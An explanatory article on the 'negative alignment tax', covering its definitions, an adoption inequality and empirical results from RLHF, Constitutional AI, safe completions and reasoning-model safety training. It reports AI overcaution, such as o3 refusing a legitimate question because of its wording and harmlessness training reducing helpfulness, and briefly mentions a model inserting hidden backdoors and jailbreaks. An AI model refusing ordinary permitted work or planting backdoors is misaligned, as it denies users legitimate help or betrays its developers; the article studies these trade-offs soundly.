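# The negative alignment tax as adoption incentive and accelerant

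## What an alignment tax is and when it is negative

In AI safety, an alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. The tax is negative when an alignment technique adds more value to the product than it costs, which some writers call an alignment windfall. The distinction matters mostly because private companies build the most capable AI systems and compete for customers. A company will probably adopt a safety technique that wins sales without outside pressure, but somebody has to persuade or compel it to use one that loses them. However, a technique that wins sales also makes AI more capable and profitable, which could bring powerful systems forward before anyone knows how to control them.

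### Alignment, capability and human feedback

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it can perform them. Its glossary defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, but does not specify whether these are a developer's, a user's, a community's or those of society as a whole. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for public institutions that support alignment work, uses the developer's intentions. For the economics of the tax, the useful definition is a middle one, under which an aligned system reliably does what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set.

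Capability and alignment are different properties. A model that writes expert code but occasionally inserts a hidden backdoor is capable and misaligned, while one that writes clumsy code but always does as asked is aligned and not very capable. The distinction is less clear to a paying customer, because a skill that the model won't apply on request is worth little. Much of the disagreement over negative alignment taxes comes from this lack of clarity.

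The standard example of a technique with a negative alignment tax is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train a base model on a broad body of text, from which it learns a great deal but gains no particular tendency to help anyone. People then rank several of its outputs from better to worse. The developers use those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new outputs approximately as the human raters would. Finally, they train the base model further (fine-tuning) so that its outputs earn high scores.

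RLHF uses rankings because most people can tell which of two answers is more helpful, even though nobody can write down a formula for "helpful". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts this as a major benefit of RLHF and reports that all the leading labs use the technique. The model learns whatever the raters reward, and a single ranking can combine a judgment about whether an answer solved the rater's problem with a judgment about whether it would hurt anybody.

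### From "no tax" to "max tax"

*Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines the tax as whatever extra resources a developer must use or give up to make sure that a system is aligned, compared with building "an unaligned alternative". The entry warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since these resources may include developer time, computing power or performance as well as money. At one extreme, which it calls "no tax", the developer loses no performance by aligning the system and so has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other, "max tax", alignment destroys all the system's performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. According to the entry, reality probably falls somewhere in between.

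Older writing on the subject assumed a substantial tax. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that aligning an advanced AI means extra code, extra testing and not always doing things the fastest way. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks.) He compared a responsible project, which hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%, with a reckless one that cuts every corner. If both had the same ideas and similar computing power, he expected the responsible project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He drew on engineering examples such as a space probe that nobody can repair after launch, and NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual price per line because it had to be almost free of bugs.

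The wiki entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with two answers to an alignment tax. The first is to pay it, which requires companies and governments to be willing to bear the extra cost and to hold a system back until it is aligned. The EA Forum's entry adds that this might come about by persuading individual actors or by helping groups coordinate so that they pay together. Christiano's second answer is to reduce the tax enough that developers choose an aligned version. Researchers could do this by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align, so that these get ahead of the rest, or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

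An alignment tax is negative when a system's alignment properties make it more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post from September 2024, proposed this as a better best case than "no tax". It called for research into techniques with this effect, on the grounds that the commercial pressure towards more capable AI is practically impossible to stop. Under this proposal, developers would still have to choose between a bit more performance and a bit more alignment, but they would start from a better position on both.

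### Leike's three kinds of tax

"Cost, delay or lost performance" are different quantities, and one can be negative while another is positive. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, separates them. It was being discussed on LessWrong by January 2023. A performance tax is a drop in what the system can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, in researcher time, computing power and pay for human raters. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

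Leike defines the performance tax more exactly. Suppose the unaligned model performs at level *Z* on some capability and the aligned one at a lower level *Z′*. The aligned model can often catch up by using more computing power when it answers, for example by producing several attempts and keeping the best. If it needs *T*% more computing power to reach *Z*, the tax is *T*%. This converts the difference in test scores into an approximate increase in the cost of running the model.

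If an aligned model always needs two attempts where an unaligned model needs one, the tax is 100%. In general, if a share *p* of tasks needs *n* attempts and the rest need one, the tax is *p* × (*n* − 1). In Leike's other example, 10% of tasks need four attempts, and he puts the tax at 40%. That figure counts the first attempt, which the unaligned model also has to make, so the tax is actually 30%.

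The performance tax is the one that can easily be negative. Leike reports that alignment training has sometimes raised benchmark scores, and that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained model, to base models of similar size. He calls this second effect usability and notes that standard benchmarks capture it poorly. Restrictions can raise the tax. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with conservative safeguards that made some legitimate uses harder, which Leike also counts as a performance tax.

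The other two taxes, development cost and delay, seem unlikely to be negative in ordinary cases, since alignment work always takes some staff and time, but they can shrink. Leike roughly estimated that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath it, and he thought most of that expense didn't depend on the model's size. The alignment pipeline took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once the team could reuse code and data. So when people say a technique has a negative alignment tax, they should mean that the total is negative because the product gains enough to outweigh both the development cost and the delay.

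Leike himself argued that the same techniques will at some point stop working on more capable models, because people struggle to judge outputs on hard tasks and need help from other AI systems. A small or negative tax on today's chatbot is therefore weak evidence about the tax on a much more capable successor.

The acceptable size of the tax also depends on what the system is for. Leike considered AI systems that do alignment research inside a lab, where there are no customers to lose. If that research would cost 1% of the next model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would add another 10%, for a total of 11%, which a lab could afford. In a competitive market, he thought, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive.

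### When a firm adopts a technique

For a commercial developer the decision comes down to an inequality. Let *V* be the value that the technique adds to the product, after subtracting any sales lost to refusals or to a later release. Let *C* be what the technique costs to develop and run. Let *R* be the net return on the best other use of the same money. Leaving safety regulation and conscience aside, the firm adopts the technique if

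*V* − *C* > *R*.

The tax is negative whenever *V* − *C* is above zero. This condition is weaker than the one for adoption, because *R* is usually above zero too. For example, a company with $10 million to spend before its next release could spend it on more training data, which would add $17 million to the product's value, so *R* is $7 million. Or it could spend the money on an alignment technique. The table shows three versions of the technique, with invented numbers in millions of dollars.

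| Value added (*V*) | Cost (*C*) | *V* − *C* | Best alternative (*R*) | Alignment tax | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 10 | −2 | 7 | positive | pass over |
| 14 | 10 | 4 | 7 | negative | pass over |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 7 | negative | adopt |

In the middle row, the technique makes the system safer and earns $4 million more than it costs, but the company still spends its money elsewhere. This can only happen when something is scarce. If investors would fund both projects, the technique displaces nothing and *R* drops to zero. But a lab can't quickly hire more experienced researchers or find more chips, and it can't add weeks to the calendar, so some displacement seems likely at most companies most of the time.

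The negative tax helps even in the middle row, where a subsidy or penalty worth slightly more than $3 million would get the company to adopt the technique, compared with slightly more than $9 million in the top row. Christiano's two answers fit the same inequality. Reducing the tax means raising *V* or lowering *C*, while getting it paid means that someone adopts the technique even though the inequality does not hold.

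A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued that if a lab knows a cheaper way to gain capability than through alignment, money spent on alignment is a positive tax, however much it earns. By that definition, the technique in the middle row has a tax of $3 million. The authors replied that this was becoming a dispute over words, and that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities, as in the bottom row. It seems clearer to treat the two conditions separately, so that a technique can have a negative tax and still be a worse investment than an alternative.

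The inequality has no term for harm to people outside the transaction, so a technique's effect on the risk of catastrophe counts only to the extent that customers, insurers or courts attach a financial cost or benefit to it.

### Whether the tax can fall below zero at all

Another commenter on the post argued that an alignment tax cannot fall below zero, and that only a particular way of implementing a technique can bring a net benefit. The commenter's example was a script that makes an AI agent think through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer can have the agent check whether the action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Checking both takes slightly longer than checking only whether it will work, so the ethical check has a small positive tax, however much the script as a whole improves the agent.

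The commenter read RLHF the same way. Creating the model may involve little alignment tax, because raters without precise instructions will reward helpful answers and decent answers together, and separating the two would take more work. Running the model still involves a tax, because it refuses requests that users wanted it to fulfil. The commenter expected that capability would, if anything, go up if the developers told the raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness.

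The authors accepted the point for techniques like the script, which a developer can aim at either goal. They argued that RLHF is different because the gain in capability is integral to how it works. As evidence, they noted that all the major labs use it, including some that "seem to hardly care about alignment per se". They considered refusals minor compared with the overall difference in behaviour between GPT-4 and its base model.

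The two sides are comparing RLHF with different things. An RLHF-trained model is a far better product than the base model, so by that comparison the tax is plainly negative. Compared with a model that had the same helpfulness training but no harmlessness training, most of that gain disappears and the refusals remain. The usual definition refers to "an unaligned alternative" without specifying which, so any claim of a negative tax needs to include its baseline. On harmlessness training in particular, the commenter seems to have the better argument, because a competitor can build the helpfulness-only model and customers will compare the two products. The exception is customers who want the refusals, such as a bank that doesn't want its chatbot coaching fraudsters.

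Another commenter in the thread objected to averaging the tax across methods. If 90% of alignment methods had a negative tax and 10% had a positive one, this commenter would ignore the negative ones and still say there was an alignment tax. That is sensible if a safe system needs all of the methods, because companies would adopt the 90% for their own benefit but still face the tax on the other 10%.

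Another argument was that a far more advanced agent pursuing goal A will do worse at A if it must also serve goal B, so aligning it to anyone else's goals always imposes a tax. The authors replied that engineers should make other people's interests part of the agent's own goal from the start, and they suspect this would help it with social skills it needs anyway. The agent might still score lower on A alone, but that counts as a tax only if someone wanted A alone.

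### Three quantities under one name

The most consequential criticism in the thread came from a commenter who thought the post had conflated three different quantities, two concerning transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) and one concerning AI in general.

- The nearest gap is the difference in difficulty between building the technologically closest safe transformative AI and building the closest dangerous one.
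- The expected gap is the difference between how hard transformative AI is likely to be if it has to be safe, and how hard it is likely to be if it may be either.
- The average drag is how much effort spent on alignment takes away from the capability or usefulness of AI in general.

The average drag can be negative while both gaps stay positive, and the commenter thought it was "way too hasty" to call that optimistic.

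Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Say the closest dangerous system is 100 units of research effort away and the closest safe one is 150, so the nearest gap is 50. Say also that one in five of the designs developers might plausibly build is safe, and that safe designs take 160 units on average and dangerous ones 110. The average over all designs is then 120, and the expected gap is 40. Suppose an alignment technique makes every AI system more useful and, through better tools and more investment, takes 20 units off every path. The average drag is negative, and companies welcome the technique. The gaps are still 50 and 40, but the closest dangerous system is now only 80 units away. If a technique instead took 60 units off the safe paths and nothing off the others, the closest safe system would be 90 units away and the closest dangerous one still 100.

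The older and newer writing on the tax is mostly about different quantities. When Yudkowsky compared a careful project with a reckless one, he was estimating something close to the nearest gap. The commercial success of RLHF is evidence about the average drag, so RLHF could keep improving chatbots for years without making his estimate less likely to be right.

The authors accepted the distinction, agreeing that a negative average drag doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. They said they weren't celebrating every capability gain that comes out of alignment research. They specifically want techniques that inherently improve both alignment and capability, by so much that anyone trying to build the most capable AI would switch to them from approaches that offer similar capability without the alignment. RLHF is only partial evidence that labs would make this switch.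 Its spread shows that labs will adopt an alignment technique that benefits them, but not that they gave up a more dangerous route to the same capability when they did.

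## What alignment techniques have cost or added in tests

Alignment techniques have improved large models more than small ones, relative to their base models. There is less evidence comparing aligned models with a tougher baseline, a model trained only to be helpful, and most of it dates from 2022. It shows a conflict between helping and avoiding harm, which larger models and better training methods have weakened. More recently, OpenAI has reduced the downsides of its safety training for users. But researchers have found that safety training can impair reasoning in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

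### Gains and losses against the base model

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Without further training, models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and the usual measure of a model's size) were given a 4,600-word prompt before each task. It contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of writing short Python functions, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt than without it, apparently because it confused them. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it.

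The result was less favourable on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The prompt slightly lowered accuracy for models of every size, although changing the test's formatting moved the scores by much more. Askell and colleagues also trained models to behave as if the prompt were present, which saves the computing power and space that a long prompt uses each time. These models had a similar small drop in accuracy on Lambada, and raters preferred the prompted model to them about 53% of the time. The prompt made the models' output less toxic, even though none of its 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing to do harm. The researchers warned that more intensive alignment work might still make models less capable.

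OpenAI's test of RLHF on GPT-3 showed a much larger gain, along with some clear losses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank the models' outputs. Raters preferred the smallest of the three resulting InstructGPT models, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A researcher's short note from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, pointed out that people with no interest in alignment should care about a result like this.

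InstructGPT's losses were on standard academic tests: SQuAD and DROP, which consist of questions about a passage; HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text; and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance, with improvements on every test, by mixing the original kind of training text back in, at eight examples per RLHF episode. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The researchers also tried a stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but this considerably lowered the outputs' reward model scores and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

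So the same model had a negative tax when measured by raters' preferences and a positive tax when measured by the tests. The raters' preferences are probably the better guide to its commercial value, because the tests covered tasks that OpenAI's customers seldom requested. Of the customer prompts that OpenAI categorised, 45.6% were requests to write something and 11.2% were requests to brainstorm. Only 2.6% were questions to be answered from a supplied text, and 3.5% were requests for classification. However, the sample came from an interface for trying out the models and left out customers who had built the models into their own products. A company that used GPT-3 to pull facts out of contracts might have noticed the drop in performance much more.

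In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless, then compared them with the base models on general knowledge, common sense and text completion. Small models got worse across a wide range of tests. Without worked examples, the two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved on every test except TriviaQA, a trivia quiz. With worked examples, they performed about as well as the base models. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes the paper's conclusion that models below about 10 billion parameters incur an alignment tax, and treats the paper as early support for the idea that alignment can add capability.

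Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming when they took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the same RLHF training, which contained no significant amount of code. The large models became better programmers and the small ones became worse. The researchers thought the large ones had probably improved at following instructions in general. They also trained a reward model on both the usual feedback and data on the quality of summaries, and it did as well on each task as a model trained for that task alone.

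The threshold of 10 billion parameters may be specific to those models and that training recipe. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it resembled what the large models would have written, which may have given them an advantage. The multiple-choice format of some tests also tends to raise large models' scores and lower small ones'. The recipe seems to matter too, because Anthropic's large models improved on HellaSwag without any of the original training text mixed in, while OpenAI's got worse on it until the researchers added that text.

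Later work hasn't fully removed the tax on academic tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF reduced models' ability in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model. The survey reports that a slight loss remained even with the remedies.

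### What RLHF cost to develop

Aligning the largest InstructGPT model took about 1.8% as much computing as training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for training on the contractors' example answers and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. Leike's guess of 5–20% covers the whole development effort, so if it is about right, most of the cost of alignment was probably for people and tools.

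For that money, OpenAI improved its model more than making it 100 times larger would have, at least on the kinds of request its customers made. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones. In the adoption inequality, *V* − *C* was above zero and also above *R*, since making the model larger was an obvious alternative use of the money. Running costs were lower too, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters needs far less computing power per answer than one with 175 billion.

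These figures are from 2022, and a company today would gain less from training its models to follow instructions. Every serious competitor already does this, so a raw base model is no longer a realistic alternative product.

### Against a model trained only to help

InstructGPT's success is mostly evidence about training for helpfulness. OpenAI told the contractors who labelled the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and reversed that order only for the final evaluations. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but had no advantage without that request. When a prompt asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. By the definition used here, InstructGPT was better aligned with its users than GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was perhaps that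 it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm.

Measuring the alignment tax of harmlessness training requires a comparison model trained only to be helpful. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained some assistants on human feedback about helpfulness alone and others on feedback about both helpfulness and harmlessness. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked for assistance with ordinary written tasks and picked the better of two replies. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm and picked the more harmful reply. The helpful-only assistants were far easier to talk into harmful behaviour, while the researchers described those trained on both as very helpful and much less harmful. The researchers still found a tension between the two goals in the finished assistants.

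The tension was starker in the reward models, which Anthropic calls preference models. The researchers trained each one on 42,000 comparisons, varying the mixture from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other. This makes sense, because a model trained only to reward compliance will score the more compliant reply to a dangerous request higher. Models trained on a mixture could learn both goals, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions.

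The same paper measured how much helpfulness a developer loses by putting more emphasis on harmlessness. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures the model's errors. The researchers used

loss = (helpfulness loss) + λ × (harmlessness loss),

where λ is the weight on harmlessness. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a model of 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one of 52 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. A model that can do this has less need to be suspicious of everyone. These are still errors in scoring answers, so they don't translate directly into a loss of sales or into Leike's measure of extra computing power.

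Part of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness came from how Anthropic had collected its data. One early assistant was hard to provoke but not very helpful, because declining to answer is easy to learn and earns a good harmlessness score. Crowdworkers in the harmlessness task always picked the more harmful reply, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and very few of good replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts. They hoped that later models would learn to explain why a request was harmful, and perhaps talk the user out of it.

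Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to build such a model in *Constitutional AI*. They gave a helpful-only assistant prompts designed to bring out harmful replies, had it criticise and rewrite each reply using a written principle, and trained a model on the rewritten replies. In a second stage, an AI model compared pairs of replies against the principles, and its choices replaced human feedback on harm. People still supplied the feedback on helpfulness. The method also reduced the development tax, because it used only about ten principles, whereas RLHF normally needs tens of thousands of human labels.

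When crowdworkers compared the 52-billion-parameter versions, the assistants trained entirely on human feedback showed a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, while those trained with AI feedback were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. This is good evidence that a better method can reduce the tax on harmlessness, but weaker evidence about the size of the tax, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The researchers say this instruction is why the helpful-only assistant and the one trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness didn't differ more in their harmlessness scores.

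*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a later Anthropic paper, tested models trained with AI feedback on a general principle about the good of humanity, with and without helpfulness data. The model trained without helpfulness data became steadily less helpful during training. Eventually it also scored worse on harmlessness, because crowdworkers marked down evasive answers. After 250 training steps, though, it was still reasonably competent and as harmless as a comparison model trained on helpfulness data and conventional harmlessness data. A third model, trained on both the general principle and helpfulness data, was as helpful as the comparison model and nearly as harmless. The tax therefore depends on the rest of the training mixture and on when the developer stops training.

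These experiments support the commenter who expected no loss of capability from raters who rewarded only helpfulness. Harmlessness training did make assistants somewhat less willing or able to help, but this effect was smaller in larger models and with better data. The comparisons with helpful-only assistants relied on crowdworkers' preferences in conversation, so they provide little evidence about whether harmlessness training affects skills such as programming. The models were also much weaker than current ones.

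### Replacing refusals with safe partial answers

For years OpenAI trained the models in ChatGPT to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows why this works badly for dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a more suspiciously worded version that asked for the same information. A model trained this way can therefore refuse honest users because of clumsy wording, while dishonest users can get help by wording their questions carefully.

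Their alternative, safe completion, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

An answer that severely violates OpenAI's content policy has *s* = 0, so it earns no reward however helpful it is. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. For example, suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, a bare refusal scores *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, and a general overview without the dangerous details scores *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview.

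Yuan and colleagues compared training in refusals with training in safe completions, using two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The versions otherwise had the same architecture, data and amount of safety training. The researchers tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and an AI model graded the answers. Safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among safe answers, it raised helpfulness slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point, on a scale from 1 to 4, on malicious prompts.

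Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed. On 2,000 prompts, mostly chosen to test help with illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. Results were similar for OpenAI's released models, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 by 90% to 85% on safety and 56% to 32% on helpfulness. That comparison is less informative because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

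On 620 biology prompts where a detailed answer could be dangerous, the controlled pair were equally safe, but the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful. AI graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The large gain on malicious prompts comes partly from the scoring, which by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest helpfulness score, general safety advice a 2, and useful alternatives a 3. Safe completion trains the model to offer advice and alternatives, so it would score well here whether or not someone with bad intentions valued them. The small gains on benign and dual-use prompts are better evidence of something customers would pay for. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that it used to refuse, so some of the improvement between o3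 and GPT-5 may come from looser rules. The controlled experiment also found a slight fall in safety on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, which the researchers think involved less severe harms.

The experiment also has no helpful-only version. Let *H* be the value to customers of a model trained only for helpfulness, *F* its value after refusal training, and *S* its value after safe-completion training. Then

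*S* − *H* = (*S* − *F*) + (*F* − *H*).

Yuan and colleagues provide good evidence that *S* − *F* is positive. The remaining term, *F* − *H*, is the effect of refusal training, which is probably negative for most customers. Unless *F* − *H* is measured, these results can't show whether *S* − *H* is positive. Switching to safe completions probably has a negative tax for a company that already trains its models to refuse. A company that does no safety training could still find that either method makes its product slightly less attractive.

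Other researchers are trying to get similar benefits without giving up firm refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in post-training research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method, applied while the model is running, keeps the same limits on what the model will do but changes the wording of the model's response so that the user gets an explanation and something constructive.

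### Safety training for reasoning models

Research on reasoning models usually compares a model with itself before safety training. This is a harder test than a comparison with a raw base model, since the reasoning model can already do the work that customers want. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax precisely. Let *J*₀ be the model's reasoning score before safety training and *J* its score afterwards. The change is

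Δ = *J* − *J*₀,

and the safety tax is the size of the drop when Δ is negative. If a model scores 70 before and 64 after, the tax is 6 points. If it scores 73 after, the definition gives no tax and the gain of 3 points doesn't count. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* goes further and defines the safety tax as something that safety training will "inevitably" cause. These definitions suit researchers who want to find and fix losses, but a literature that uses them will tend to under-report negative taxes.

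*Safety Tax* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, studied the effects of training a model first to reason and then to be safe. The reasoning training made the model less safe. The safety training restored its safety but significantly lowered its accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. DirectRefusal, a dataset that trains models to refuse outright, restored more safety than the SafeChain dataset but also lowered accuracy more.

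Huang and colleagues considered whether accuracy fell because the safety data didn't match the model's own style. SafeChain's examples came from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, so the researchers suspected that a closely related model would absorb them more easily and lose less accuracy. But when they trained a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on SafeChain, harmful answers also fell by less than in other models. Better-matched data may therefore reduce the tax mainly because it changes the model less.

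Other studies have found that training a model for either safety or reasoning can weaken the other. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews work by Li and colleagues, who found that training on written-out reasoning can severely damage a model's safety, and by Fang and colleagues, who found the same in models that handle images as well as text. Zhang and colleagues got a better balance between safety and reasoning by using safety examples with shorter reasoning. Among the attempted remedies the paper reviews, one freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest, and another uses examples that prompt the model to apply safety knowledge it already has.

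*SAVeR$^2$* proposes fine-tuning the model to consider safety in its reasoning, then selecting training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally applying reinforcement learning with several rewards that a program can check. The aim is to improve safety without reducing general capability, which earlier remedies only partly achieved, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*.

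*Safety Tax* limits its conclusion to training in sequence, reasoning first and safety second. OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards helpfulness and safety in the same stage, so the loss in reasoning ability could be smaller, but Yuan and colleagues report results on safety-related prompts, not reasoning benchmarks. A company with plenty of data and computing power may also be able to tune the training mixture in ways that small research teams can't. The published losses on open models are probably a better guide to what happens when someone adds safety training to a finished model than to how much capability the largest developers lose.

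*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, instead of only its final answer, improves both capability and alignment. Its main evidence is OpenAI's o1, which it says did four times better than the previous model on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its limits). But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding each step. Yuan and colleagues explain that OpenAI also trained o1 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the company's content policies before it replies. That could account for much of the improvement in safety, and the rest of the training for the improvement in capability. The example shows that a developer can release a model that is better at reasoning and harder to misuse than the one before, but not that the same model would have been worse at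 reasoning without the safety training.

### The comparisons side by side

| Technique | Source | What was compared | Cost or gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt showing a helpful assistant | Askell and colleagues | Same model without the prompt, on Python tests | Smaller models lost accuracy; models of 13 and 52 billion parameters gained |
| RLHF, mainly for helpfulness | Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 of the same size | Raters preferred it 85% of the time; some losses on reading and translation tests remained |
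| Computing for the same training | Ouyang and colleagues | Computing used to train GPT-3 | About 1.8% extra |
| Full development of InstructGPT | *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* | Development cost of GPT-3 | Roughly 5–20% extra, by Leike's guess |
| RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness | Bai and colleagues | Base model, on academic tests | Small models lost; models of 13 and 52 billion parameters gained without worked examples and stayed level with them |
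| Ten times more weight on harmlessness | Bai and colleagues | Reward model with equal weights | Accuracy on helpfulness fell 7.4% at 13 million parameters and 1.5% at 52 billion |
| AI feedback on harmlessness | Bai and colleagues, *Constitutional AI* | Assistants trained on human feedback | Less harmful at a given level of helpfulness |
| AI feedback without helpfulness data | *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* | Model trained for both goals | Steadily less helpful as training continued |
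| Safe completions | Yuan and colleagues | Same setup with refusal training | More helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%; 90% of answers safe, against 87% |
| Safety training after reasoning training | *Safety Tax* | Same reasoning model before safety training | Lower accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks, with the larger loss from outright refusals |

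## Why competing firms adopt techniques that pay for themselves

The main hope behind the negative alignment tax is that even companies that don't care about safety could adopt safety techniques, because they would otherwise lose customers to competitors that used them. Cameron Berg, Judd Rosenblatt and colleagues at AE Studio, a technology consultancy that now also does alignment research, have developed this argument since 2024.

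### AE Studio's argument

*The case for a negative alignment tax* calls the commercial pull towards more capable AI a "trillion dollar attractor state". It argues that a realistic plan must therefore lead to highly capable AI without endangering humanity. For this reason, it ranks a negative tax above no tax, although many people who worry about AI would consider the extra capability a drawback.

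The best case Berg, Rosenblatt and colleagues can imagine is a technique with a negative tax that is guaranteed to eliminate the risk of extinction. In the comments, Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, imagined a safety technique so useful that "even as greedy capitalists, we have no choice" but to adopt it.

They don't claim that anyone has found such a technique, and they doubt that RLHF will work on much more capable systems. They also think it would be unwise to continue capabilities work without robust techniques of this kind. They place their hopes in "prosocial" designs, in which the AI predicts and weighs how its decisions affect others as part of its reasoning. Users might prefer an AI that cooperates well, and they expect that such an AI would not want to kill everyone. One such approach, self-other overlap, trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways internally.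 AE Studio says it has few side effects on capability, so its tax is probably nearer to zero than clearly negative.

The post grew out of an AE Studio survey of about 125 grant-funded alignment researchers, reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024). AE Studio recruited almost all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 70% disagreed, somewhat or strongly, with the statement that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities. About 65% disagreed that alignment research and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents also guessed how the rest of the field would answer, and greatly overestimated its hostility to capabilities work.

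Most respondents tolerate the overlap, but these answers don't show that they think alignment pays for itself. Someone who believes that alignment reduces a model's performance by 20% would still deny that the two goals are mutually exclusive. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* suggests instead that researchers think capabilities work is moving too fast for alignment research to speed it up much. The sample was self-selected and mostly under 30, although 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so many of them would at least like someone to try to resist the pressure that AE Studio considers inescapable.

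### Solar panels, fighter jets and models that keep learning

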